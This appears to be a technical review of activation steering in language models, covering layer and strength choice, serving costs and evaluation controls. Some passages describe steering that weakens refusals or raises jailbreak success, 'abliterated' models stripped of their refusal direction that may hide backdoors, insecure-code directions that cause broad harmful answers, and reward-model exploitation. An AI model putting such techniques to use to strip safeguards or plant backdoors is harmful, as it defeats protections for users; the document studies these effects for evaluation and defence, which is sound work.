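Most researchers steer near the middle of the network. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 21 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. The usual reasoning is that early layers haven't yet combined the words into anything like a tone or an intention, while near the top too few layers remain to act on the change. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) applied very strong steering at several depths and examined which next tokens became most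 probable. Steering at middle and late layers favored tokens more closely related to the concept than steering at early layers did.

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, found the strongest effect in Llama 3.1 70B at layer 35 of 80, and a much weaker one at layer 25. (Their results also list layers 35 and 62 for an 8-billion-parameter model that has only 32, so the exact figures need caution.)

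The best layer depends on the behavior too. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) chose layers using only the data from which they computed the directions. For Qwen3-14B, they chose layer 20 for continuing in French and layer 28 for making text less toxic. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they chose a later layer for French (24) than for toxicity (18). Probe accuracy is a poor guide to where steering works, so it is safest to try a few layers on held-out prompts.

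Some methods steer several neighboring layers, such as layers 17 to 19 of Qwen3-8B in *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026). Adding $\alpha v$ at three layers adds $3\alpha v$ to the residual stream, so a strength tuned for one layer will be too large for three. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) uses this effect to control steering strength, varying the set of steered layers more than the multiplier.

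### Token positions

A language model processes a request in two phases (*PrefixBench-H100*, 2026). During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and caches each token's attention keys and values, which are the numbers it uses to compute attention for later tokens. During decoding, it generates one token at a time and reads the cache at every step.

Steering the prompt changes the stored keys and values in the layers above the steered one. Every later token attends to them, so the direction continues to affect generation without being added again, though the effect may fade as unsteered text accumulates. Steering the prompt can also change how the model interprets the question. Steering only the generated tokens doesn't change that interpretation, and it adds the direction again at each step. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer every position in the prompt, while Luo and colleagues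 steer only the positions after it.

Steering can easily start one token too late, because the model predicts the first generated token from the hidden state of the *last prompt token*. If a program steers only after the prompt, the first generated token stays the same, so steering can't change the answer in a one-letter multiple-choice test.

One can also steer at only a single step. Subramani and colleagues reproduced whole sentences this way, but they had optimized each vector to store one particular sentence. A mean difference contains much less information, and there is little reason to expect the effect of adding it once to last through a long answer.

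### Addition, projection and rotation

Take a hidden state $h=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and a direction $\hat v=(1,0)$ of length one.

- Addition with strength 2 gives $(5,4)$, of length 6.4.
- Projection removes whatever part of $h$ lies along $\hat v$, which gives $(0,4)$. The formula is $h-(h\cdot\hat v)\hat v$.
- Rotation turns $h$ towards $\hat v$ and keeps its length. Turning it halfway gives about $(4.5,2.2)$.

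Projection suits removing a behavior, because it subtracts only as much of the direction as each state contains. Addition can also introduce a behavior, which projection can't, but it shifts every state by the same amount, including those that already contain much of the direction.

Rotation is meant to keep hidden states at a length that later layers normally receive. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) scales the state to length one, rotates it and restores its original length. Because each later layer normalizes its input before using it, addition also acts mostly as a rotation on the next layer's input. Unlike rotation, though, addition makes the running sum longer, so the updates from later layers have less effect on it.

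Xenos and colleagues compared the operators on four benchmarks. On emotions, scored from 0 to 100, the unsteered models averaged 17 to 23. Adding a mean difference raised the average to 59–79, while rotation within a fixed plane reached only 18–27. A third operator, which rescales and shifts each entry of the hidden state at several layers, scored 50–52 on emotions but beat plain addition on personality traits in two of the three models. Xenos and colleagues count only settings where fluency and relevance both stay above 85%, so rotation may have shifted emotion more at settings they excluded. Still, these results give no reason to prefer rotation by default.

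### Strength relative to the hidden state

Hidden states differ in length between models, layers and tokens, and they usually grow towards the top because each layer adds to the running sum. Xenos and colleagues therefore make the push a fixed fraction $\rho$ of each token's own norm (its length):

$$h' = h + \rho\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v .$$

If the hidden state $h$ has norm 50 and the relative strength is 0.1, the shift has length 5. A shift of 5 is half the length of a state with norm 10, but only 1% of the length of one with norm 500. If the steering direction $\hat v$ is at right angles to $h$, a relative strength of 0.1 turns the state by about 6 degrees, and a relative strength of 1 turns it by 45 degrees.

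Relative strength makes settings easier to carry from one layer to another, but two pushes of equal length can still disturb the model very differently. Luo and colleagues show why with an approximation for small pushes:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\alpha^2\, v^\top F v .$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to a change in each direction. Two vectors of the same length can have very different values of $v^\top F v$. Luo and colleagues therefore compare directions at the same side effect, measured by the average KL divergence on neutral text, rather than at the same length.

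### Choosing strength by a side-effect budget

The approximation also gives a quick way to find the right strength. KL grows with the square of $\alpha$, so its square root grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and one can interpolate along a straight line. Suppose strengths of 0.1 and 0.2 produce side effects of 0.01 and 0.04, and the budget is 0.0225. The square roots are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.15, so

$$\alpha = 0.1 + (0.2-0.1)\,\frac{0.15-0.10}{0.20-0.10} = 0.15 .$$

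Interpolating in KL itself would give 0.142, which uses only about 89% of the budget.

The square law is approximate, so the next step is to measure the side effect at 0.15. If it is too high, 0.15 replaces 0.2 as the upper end of the range. Otherwise, it replaces 0.1 as the lower end. Two or three rounds are usually enough. Luo and colleagues search in a similar way until the divergence, measured on neutral prompts over 16 tokens, is between 0.09 and 0.11. They don't look at the behavior they want to change during the search, so they can't pick a strength because it makes a direction look good.

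The budget only sets an upper limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the strength at which output visibly breaks down, then choosing a lower strength that produces the most of the wanted behavior while staying within a quality limit. Measuring the behavior at several strengths is worthwhile because stronger steering doesn't always produce more of it. In a few of their tests, the concept became rarer over some range of strengths, when punctuation became the most probable next token. Output quality also needs separate tests, because average divergence doesn't measure it.

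*Neural Procedural Memory* chooses the steering strength separately at each token. It tries a fixed set of strengths and keeps the largest one whose divergence at that token stays under a threshold. This detects tokens that are sensitive to steering, which an average over many texts would hide, but each extra strength requires another pass through the layers above the steered one.

### What too much strength does

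In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze, steering with a mean difference changes the probability of a token $z$ to

$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)},$$

where $M(z)$ is how much more probable the token is, on a log scale, after texts with the concept than after texts without it. A token gains probability only while its $M$ is above the current average, and the average rises with $\alpha$.

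Suppose the next token can be "the", "happy" or "ecstatic", with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and $M$ values of 0, 1 and 2. Steering at strength 2.25 raises the probability of "happy" to 0.32. At strength 5, "happy" falls to 0.06 and "ecstatic" rises to 0.94. Moderate steering makes several related words more likely, but strong steering concentrates probability on the most extreme one, which the model then repeats. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall across eleven real models. At strength 200, the most probable tokens for a "joy" direction included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

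They also prove that if someone steers every position in a real transformer and keeps raising the strength, the next-token probabilities eventually stop depending on the prompt. This happens because the final normalization divides by the length of the hidden state, so the steering vector eventually dominates the result. The damage therefore levels off at very large strengths, where the square law and the interpolation both fail.

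This explains collapse but not why steering so often misfires at ordinary strengths. Azizi and colleagues, in their curvature analysis of October 2026, trace that to the few sharp directions along which the output is most sensitive. Split the vector into components $c_i$ along the eigenvectors of $F$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the sensitivity along each. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\sum_i \lambda_i\,c_i^2 .$$

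If 2.6% of the vector's squared length lies along directions a thousand times as sensitive as the rest, that part causes $26/(26+0.974)$, or 96%, of the divergence.

Azizi and colleagues measured the 2.6% figure in Llama 3.1 8B. At strength 3, the divergence between steered and unsteered predictions was about 19, which means that a typical token from one distribution is $e^{19}$, or about 180 million, times less probable under the other. Removing the sharp part cut the divergence to between a quarter and a third of its original value, so Azizi and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they attribute essentially all of the divergence to that part.

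The problem also grows during generation. In Mistral 7B, the divergence at layer 14 increased 3.8-fold over 100 tokens with the ordinary mean difference and 2.5-fold with its sharp part removed, probably because each new token attends to more steered states than the last.

Sharp directions affect the text differently depending on the input, so they can reverse the intended effect. Mean-difference vectors meant to make Qwen 2.5 7B refuse harmful requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%, depending on the layer. With the sharp part removed, the same vectors raised the rate to 88–98%. Flipping the sign of the original vector wasn't an adequate fix, since at layer 10 it gave a refusal rate of 68%, compared with 98% for the cleaned vector.

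Removing principal components of the hidden states wouldn't have the same effect, because the directions of greatest variance overlapped with those of greatest sensitivity no more than random directions would. Removing too many directions also worsens results. For sycophancy in Llama, removing five worked best, and removing 25 worked less well. The theory behind the method covers only strength 1 and a loss on a single token, so the evidence that the method works at higher strengths and in longer texts is experimental.

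### Pushes that fade, adapt or switch off

The simplest choice is to add the direction at a constant strength, which can keep working over long conversations. Xenos and colleagues steered 20-turn conversations with a direction they had filtered to remove variation shared with other concepts. It kept a combined concept and fluency score of 80%, while other steering methods drifted.

Constant pushes do worse when only the start of an answer needs help. Xie steered Gemma 2 models towards step-by-step math with a strength that falls at each generated token $t$:

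$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1+0.5\,t)^k}.$$

With $\alpha=400$ and $k=3$, the strength is 400 at the first token, 50 two tokens later and about 3 by the ninth. At a constant strength of 600, the smaller model's answers collapsed into repetition. A constant strength of 200 kept some accuracy but did worse than the decaying strength. The larger model scored best with $k=3$ on GSM8K and $k=4$ on SVAMP, and slower decay lowered its accuracy. For formatting tasks such as writing in lowercase, Xie kept the strength constant, which makes sense because every word of the answer has to follow the format.

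A program can also adapt the push to the prompt. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, do this in two separate ways. A gate first decides whether to steer at all. It takes prompts known to need steering and finds the main directions $V$ along which their hidden states vary around the average $\mu$. For a new prompt it computes

$$s=\frac{\lVert V^\top(h-\mu)\rVert^2}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2},$$

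the share of the prompt's deviation from $\mu$ that lies along those directions. A high share means full steering, and below a threshold the strength drops quickly towards zero.

If the gate opens, a small trained network builds a vector for that prompt by mixing several precomputed directions and adding a correction. Each direction is the center of a cluster of differences between good and bad answers. Weng and colleagues turned off each part one at a time in Qwen 2.5 7B. The jailbreaks in the table are prompts that disguise a harmful request, and GSM8K measures how much performance on ordinary math suffers.

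| Steering | Truthful answers | Jailbreaks resisted | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 4% | 97% |
| Fixed direction with gate | 50.9% | 88% | 94% |
| Input-dependent, no gate | 54.8% | 97% | 34% |
| Input-dependent with gate | 54.3% | 97% | 95% |

The gate accounts for nearly all of the protection to math ability, even with an ordinary fixed direction. Using an input-dependent vector instead raises truthfulness by 3 points and jailbreak resistance by 9. With a fixed BiPO vector applied to every input, the model resisted all of these jailbreaks, but its GSM8K accuracy fell to 41%. For most uses I expect a detector and a fixed direction to be the better choice, since they need much less training.

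Any gate makes steering depend on its detector, and Weng and colleagues point out that an attacker could look for harmful prompts that don't trigger it. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens or disables the push when a prompt looks unlike the data used to compute the direction. It also pushes less when the hidden state already fits the target, which suits introducing a behavior wherever it is missing. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* instead allows more change where the state already expresses the feature, which suits strengthening a behavior where it already occurs.

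### A separate vector for every position

At the far end from one fixed direction, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, optimize a new vector $u_t$ for every position $t$ of the answer to every prompt. Their method, MISVO, uses no external data, but needs a program that can score finished answers while the user waits. It maximizes

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{t} u_t^\top F_t\,u_t ,$$

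where the penalty is the same small-push approximation to KL as before. The method samples 16 answers, scores them, and moves each $u_t$ towards the tokens that the better answers used at that position. It repeats this 16 times and returns the best of all 256 answers. For the two larger models it samples 1,024.

MISVO adds its vectors just before the output matrix. Subramani and colleagues found that a single vector added there could hardly get a model to reproduce a sentence. MISVO removes much of that limit by using a different vector at each position, so each position gets its own changes to the scores of vocabulary tokens. For a 512-token answer from Llama 3 8B, these vectors contain about 2.1 million numbers, which the program discards after one prompt. A fixed direction has 4,096 numbers and can be reused.

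The table compares MISVO with picking the best of the same number of unsteered answers, and with AISP, an earlier method that also optimizes vectors for each position. The preference results are reward model scores, and the code results are percentages of unit tests passed.

| Task and model | Best unsteered answer | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
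| Preference, Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Preference, Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Preference, Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| Code, LFM2.5 1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Code, Gemma 3 4B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Code, Llama 3 8B | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

Entesari and colleagues count six wins in seven, but in the last row MISVO only ties with no steering. The gains are modest for the extra time and memory. On one H200 processor, MISVO took 49 seconds per prompt with the smallest model and 167 seconds with Gemma, about twice as long as sampling the same number of answers, and it used about three times the memory. Sampling roughly twice as many unsteered answers would take the same time and close some of the gap. The reward model that guides the search also grades the result, so part of the gain may come from answers that exploit flaws in its scoring. The comparison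 doesn't include ordinary steering with a fixed direction, so we can't tell how much the separate vectors add to it.

The effect of the penalty is the more useful finding for anyone who works with fixed directions. Without the penalty, the vectors for LFM2.5 were 1.4 times as long, but the divergence from the original model was 3.4 times as large. The extra length would account for only about a doubling of the divergence. Penalizing the vectors' plain length instead kept the divergence below 1 but left the reward lower than that of the best unsteered answer.

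### Running costs and serving

Adding a fixed direction takes very little arithmetic. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it requires about 4,000 multiplications and additions per token, while the model performs about 8 billion. Each direction takes up 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so a server can keep thousands of directions in memory.

Software can make steering much slower than the added computation alone would. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) reported about 10 milliseconds per token without steering and 15 with it on an H100 processor, and the gap widened with larger batches. The addition can't account for 5 milliseconds, so most of the delay probably comes from interrupting the model's optimized code to run it. Changing the cached keys and values once, right after the prompt, kept the time at about 10 milliseconds. Input-dependent steering needn't take much longer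 than other steering. *FineSteer* took 40.43 milliseconds per token and a simpler gated method took 40.38, though Weng and colleagues give no time for the unsteered model.

Reusing the cache between requests needs more care. Many requests begin with the same long instructions, and serving programs avoid processing them again. vLLM, a widely used serving program, divides the prompt into blocks and recognizes each block by its tokens and all the tokens before it, as *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) explains. Steering the prompt changes the keys and values above the steered layer but not the tokens, so a program that compares only tokens would give one user's steered cache to another user who asked for no steering. Including the direction and strength in the block's label prevents this, but fewer requests can then share a cache.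 Steering only after the prompt also avoids the problem, because the prompt's cache is then the same with or without steering.

The largest models don't fit on one processor. If each processor holds whole layers, only the one with the steered layer needs the vector. More often, each processor holds a slice of every layer and computes part of that layer's output, and the processors then sum the parts. The vector must be added to that sum exactly once, because if four processors each added it to their own part, the steering would be four times too strong. Desai and colleagues built steering into a four-processor system of this kind and ran models of up to 70 billion parameters, using the cache normally and making no extra passes through the model. They report about 20 tokens per second for the largest model while also recording activations, but a caption in the paper still contains a reminder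 to replace dummy values, so the speeds are less certain than the finding that the method works.

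## Testing whether a direction does what it is meant to do

A good test of a politeness direction compares the steered answers with those from several other runs, each of which rules out one other explanation for the increase in politeness. More polite answers alone don't prove that the direction works. Strong steering in any direction disrupts a model, which may then write short, bland answers that happen to score as polite. An instruction to be polite might also have made the answers more polite.

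### The runs to compare

After choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength, run the same new prompts with the same decoding settings in each of these ways:

| Run | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The direction, on held-out prompts | The settings happened to suit the prompts used for tuning |
| Strength zero | The model already behaves this way |
| Random directions with the same side effect | Any disturbance of this size would do it |
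| The reversed direction | The score rises whichever way one pushes |
| An instruction in the prompt, no steering | Asking would have worked as well |

Held-out prompts are prompts that played no part in computing the direction or choosing its settings. The second condition is easy to forget, but choosing the best of many settings on the same prompts used to score it inflates the score. Jørgensen and Hansen tried twenty strengths for each sparse-autoencoder feature, while their prompting baseline had nothing to tune. If twenty settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 0.05, the highest score will on average be about 0.09 too high. Scoring the chosen setting on new prompts removes this bias.

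Random directions used as controls should match the direction being tested in side effect as well as length. A direction no better than random would still beat all of $k$ random ones with probability $1/(k+1)$, so getting that probability down to 5% takes nineteen random directions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which random vectors weakened refusal of harmful requests, so a drop in refusals may have nothing to do with the data used to compute a direction.

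In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter control. They randomly split the training texts into two groups, ignoring the labels, and compute the mean difference as usual. The resulting vector reflects the same subjects and writing style as the real direction but no systematic difference in behavior. With many texts, it is also very short, so it needs rescaling for a fair comparison.

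The reversed run splits the effect of steering in two. If $s(\alpha)$ is the average score at strength $\alpha$, then

$$s(\alpha)-s(0) = \underbrace{\frac{s(\alpha)-s(-\alpha)}{2}}_{\text{depends on the sign}} + \underbrace{\frac{s(\alpha)+s(-\alpha)}{2}-s(0)}_{\text{same for both signs}} .$$

A direction that works as intended has a large first part. A large second part suggests that disturbance is affecting the score. The split doesn't work when the behavior is already absent, because pushing in the opposite direction can't reduce it further.

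Sometimes the sign itself is wrong. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in individual attention heads that separate texts with a concept from texts without it, yet suppress the concept when added and promote it when subtracted. Measuring the hidden state after steering wouldn't expose the problem, because

$$(h+\alpha v)\cdot v = h\cdot v + \alpha\lVert v\rVert^2 .$$

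The reading along $v$ goes up for any positive strength, whatever the model then writes. Only the output can settle the question.

The output needs separate scores for the target behavior, for fluency and for abilities that steering should leave alone, such as arithmetic, because a combined score does not show which one failed. AxBench, for example, grades a reply on how well it expresses the concept, answers the question and reads fluently, then takes the harmonic mean. A fluent reply that expresses the concept fully but barely answers the question gets grades of 2, 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5. A fluent reply that answers the question but only hints at the concept also gets 1.5.

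### Why multiple-choice scores mislead

Many steering tests give the model a question with two lettered answers and check which letter is more probable. This takes little compute and gives an exact result, but it ignores how probable the two letters are overall. If steering leaves A with a probability of 0.001 and B with 0.003, the test counts B as the model's answer, although 99.6% of the time the model would write neither letter.

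Steering also has little chance to do damage in a one-letter answer. If each steered token has a 1% chance of ruining the answer, 99% of one-token answers are unharmed, but only 13% of 200-token answers are.

Multiple choice can overstate the benefit too. COLD-Steer reversed a model's multiple-choice answers about coordinating with other AI systems, but the model's free text moved slightly in the opposite direction. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* describes an evaluation with standardized comparisons and proper baselines, in which contrastive activation addition was less effective for a variety of behaviors than earlier work had reported. The probabilities of the answer letters are still useful for a first pass over layers and strengths, but the final score should come from the kind of text the model will write in use, or from decisions in a realistic task if its choices matter.

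### Steered summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested mean differences on a practical writing task. They steered thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models (0.6 to 70 billion parameters) while the models summarized messenger chats (SAMSum), news articles (NEWTS) and scientific papers (arXiv). For each property, they computed a direction from 100 contrast pairs and usually scored 250 summaries per setting.

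These are average scores for the 1-billion-parameter Llama on news articles. "Prompt for" means the prompt told the model to show more of the property, and "prompt against" means it told the model to show less. Lower readability scores mean simpler language, which positive steering is meant to produce.

| Property | −2 | −1 | Unsteered | +1 | +2 | Prompt against | Prompt for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
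| Topic focus | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| Readability | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 | 7.19 | 5.00 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Sentiment passes the reversal test. At strength 1, the part of the effect that depends on the sign is 0.25 and the part common to both signs is 0.03. At strength 2 they are 0.67 and 0.20, so the sign still matters most, but the common part grew by a larger factor. Raising the strength from 1 to 2 did not make the language simpler, and the readability scores varied much more. The positive prompt moved sentiment further than steering at strength 1 did, to 0.27 against 0.20, although Braun and colleagues write that strength 1 matches or exceeds prompting for topic and sentiment.

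Summary quality fell in two stages as the steering strength rose. First, the summaries included made-up facts that suited the direction, such as happy events that were not in the article. Sentiment steering caused far more of this than readability steering. At higher strengths, the summaries became repeated words associated with the direction. All the models lost substantial quality above a strength of about 2 in either direction, though larger models lost less.

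The automatic measures detect the second stage more easily than the first. Braun and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model), repetition by counting distinct pairs of words or characters, and accuracy by similarity to reference summaries. A summary with one invented event can still share most of its words with the reference. For sentiment in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, these scores stayed stable up to a strength of 1.5, but the summaries could still have contained false statements.

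Toxicity was much harder to induce. Steering had little effect up to a strength of about 2, and beyond that the models often repeated toxic keywords instead of writing a toxic summary. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. The reversed direction was not a useful control because the unsteered summaries contained almost no toxicity to remove. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, steering towards toxicity also made summaries more negative, but steering sentiment barely changed toxicity.

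Prompting preserved quality much better than steering, but gave weaker control in small models and about equal control in large ones. Using both worked best at moderate steering strengths. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt moved sentiment to about 0.5. Without the prompt, this took a strength of 1.5. The combination can reduce quality more than steering alone at the same strength, so its advantage comes from needing less steering. Switching steering off at tokens whose hidden states already lay beyond the average positive example also reduced the damage to quality, but weakened the effect.

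### When the automatic checker is wrong

Steering can make programs that check formatting or grammar give misleading results, even though they seem safer than a language model acting as judge. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. The researchers studied conflicts between the system prompt, where a developer sets rules, and the user's message. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. They tried to raise this figure for four kinds of conflict by steering at layer 12 with the average of four probe directions, one for each kind.

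In one test, the system prompt required the present tense and the user asked for the past tense, in an answer about saving money. At steering strength 5, the model switched to the future tense and gave useless advice: "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money". The answer passed because the checker mainly counted past-tense verbs and treated their absence as present tense. A checker that looked for present-tense verbs would have rejected it.

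Another direction got a compliance score of 0.276, about double the unsteered score of 0.132, while 98.3% of its answers were repetition loops. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore added a rule-based quality filter and computed

$$\text{genuine compliance} = \frac{\text{unbroken answers that follow the system prompt}}{\text{all unbroken answers}} .$$

By this measure, steering with the averaged direction raised compliance from 0.132 to 0.530 at strength 7. Compliance reached only 0.156 when steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes inside the model.

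Genuine compliance is a better score, but it excludes broken answers from the denominator too, so it doesn't show how many answers broke. In a run of 768 answers with 98.3% loops, the score would be based on about thirteen answers. The share of unbroken answers should therefore be reported with it. A filter for broken text may also let through fluent answers in the future tense. The combination of instructions in the money example apparently scored 0.95 at strength 7, but some of the answers counted as compliant could be in the wrong tense.

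Reading the highest-scoring answers is the obvious safeguard. Balp-Straffon and colleagues audited their checkers against actual answers and ended up revising 19 of 41.

### Sixteen models with backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular trigger in the input switches on. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in sixteen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were worried about "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models from which someone has removed the refusal direction. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their names, and the uploaders are mostly individuals. Removing the refusal direction already changes the weights, so a backdoor added at the same time would be hard to notice.

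One test used a direction computed from six questions that Anthropic had used to build probes for detecting backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the model. If the only comparison had been with the unsteered model, a fall in backdoor activity could have been mistaken for success.

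A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. The failure is evidence against using this probe direction as a remedy, but the probe could still be useful as a detector, and other directions might still work as remedies.

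### Some prompts resist

A direction can have a good average effect and still lower the score on many prompts. One that raises the score by 1 on three quarters of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest has an average effect of 0.5, the same as one that raises every score by 0.5. The second is much safer to deploy. A test should therefore report the share of prompts whose scores moved the intended way, alongside the average.

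*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that steering at standard strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the model's relative preference between the two answers, but the text often became incoherent or off-topic. Raising the strength for the prompts that need it also steers all the others more strongly. Results were similarly split in Llama's instruction conflicts, where compliance averaged 0.530 but exceeded 0.65 in six of the eight combinations of conflict and direction and stayed near zero in the other two.

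Researchers don't agree on why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, proposes that the outcome depends on both a central axis and a plane at right angles to it, which contains sensitive and insensitive sectors. If that is right, no single direction will suit every input, however well one estimates it.

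Differences between concepts seem more predictable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how accessible a concept's representation is to the model's output. In five models, a concept's best score across layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Some concepts were present in the hidden states but poorly aligned with the output, and steering had no effect on them. The score could save effort on concepts that steering won't affect, but the correlations come from controlled families of concepts and don't identify the individual prompts on which steering will fail.

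*SteeringControl* (2025) tested five methods on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that performance depended on the combination of method, model and behavior. Poor combinations strongly affected behaviors that nobody meant to steer.

### One vector, four tasks

A direction's effect at strength 2 may not predict its effect at strength 4. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector $v$ together with four strengths. Adding $\alpha_1 v$ steers a model towards one task, such as writing with negative sentiment, while adding $\alpha_2 v$, $\alpha_3 v$ or $\alpha_4 v$ each steers it towards a different task. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well towards their own task but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated task.

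The experiments contradict two ideas that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, set out in 2024 as part of the linear representation hypothesis. One is that a longer vector means more of the same feature. The other is that adding two features' vectors represents both features together.

A toy network shows how steering along one direction can produce different tasks at different strengths. Suppose that at strength $\alpha$, one neuron computes $a=\max(0,\alpha-1)$ and another computes $b=\max(0,\alpha-3)$. The next layer pushes towards task A by $a-3b$ and towards task B by $b$. The pushes towards A and B are then 1 and 0 at strength 2, and 0 and 1 at strength 4. Real models contain vast numbers of such thresholds, and we can use gradient descent to search for a vector that crosses them at useful strengths.

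The obvious objection is that Hewitt optimized the vectors to behave strangely, whereas nobody optimizes a mean difference to do so. Hewitt replies that averages in a space of thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving quality. Anyone who considers mean differences more natural would need a definition of "natural" that excludes the counterexamples.

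The objection still has some force, because the experiments prove that such vectors exist but not that ordinary methods often produce them. Hewitt accepts that additive steering and linear probes work well and that some directions may be truly linear. In Braun and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama, sentiment rose steadily with strength, much as expected if the effect were linear. Hewitt objects to relying on linearity without checking it. In practice, checking means testing each strength that users can select, and testing two directions together before combining them.

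Good steering also doesn't show what a direction represents. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, added perturbations at right angles to working vectors and found that the resulting vectors steered almost as well. If the output barely responds to some direction $w$, then adding $w$ to a steering vector $v$ barely changes its effect, and we can't tell from behavior whether $v$ or $v+w$ is the "real" one.

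In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B into sparse-autoencoder features, covering 950 concepts and four steering methods, and checked whether each concept's own feature was among the top twenty. It was there at most 0.4% of the time, no more than expected by chance. A vector can therefore make a model write about baseball without containing anything recognizable as baseball. The autoencoder may partly explain the low rate, since it learns to reconstruct hidden states and not the differences between them.

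### Harm outside the target

Directions taken from narrowly fine-tuned models can cause harmful behavior in unrelated areas. Cao and colleagues took a direction from a copy of Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned to write insecure code and added it to the original model. Coherent harmful answers became more common in all sixteen categories of request they tested, most of which had nothing to do with programming. Directions from models fine-tuned on three other narrow subjects had similar broad effects.

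The effect first grew with steering strength, then declined as the text became incoherent. A low harm score at high strength may therefore mean only that the text is too incoherent to be harmful. Tests should measure both harm and coherence at several strengths.

Steering vectors need safety tests even when their purpose is harmless. Cao and colleagues cite work in which vectors for producing formats such as JSON, or for reducing needless refusals, made jailbreaks more successful. Checking only whether the JSON is valid would not reveal this. Running a small set of harmful requests with and without steering adds little work to any test.

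### Is steering better than asking?

In AxBench, prompting scored far higher than steering with the mean difference, though better-trained vectors closed much of the gap. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained steering to imitate prompting. Like steering, an instruction changes the model's hidden states, and one can measure the change by running the model on the same answer with and without the instruction and subtracting the hidden states. Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompting changes the hidden states strongly at some tokens and barely at others, a pattern that adding the same vector at every token can't reproduce.

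Their method lets each hidden state determine its own push:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot h + b)\,v .$$

Training fits $w$, $b$ and $v$ while the model's weights stay frozen. Because training can leave out examples in which the instruction failed, the method may outperform the prompts it learned from. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, the best versions compared favorably with prompting on AxBench.

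AxBench may overrate such methods, though. Its only measures of unwanted effects are whether the reply follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that AxBench's concepts are often very fine-grained, because they come from sparse-autoencoder features, and that its prompts were not designed to test those concepts.

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far. They tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models with 500 concepts, and also measured knowledge, math, reading comprehension, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. They ran the most resource-intensive tests on 50 concepts. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a short instruction for each concept.

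Every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than this baseline also caused more side effects overall. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, applied at every layer of the larger model, raised the concept grade by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2 but lowered the other scores by an average of 0.12 on a normalized scale. Trained methods generally offered a better trade-off than those computed without optimization, and stronger steering generally increased both the concept's expression and the side effects.

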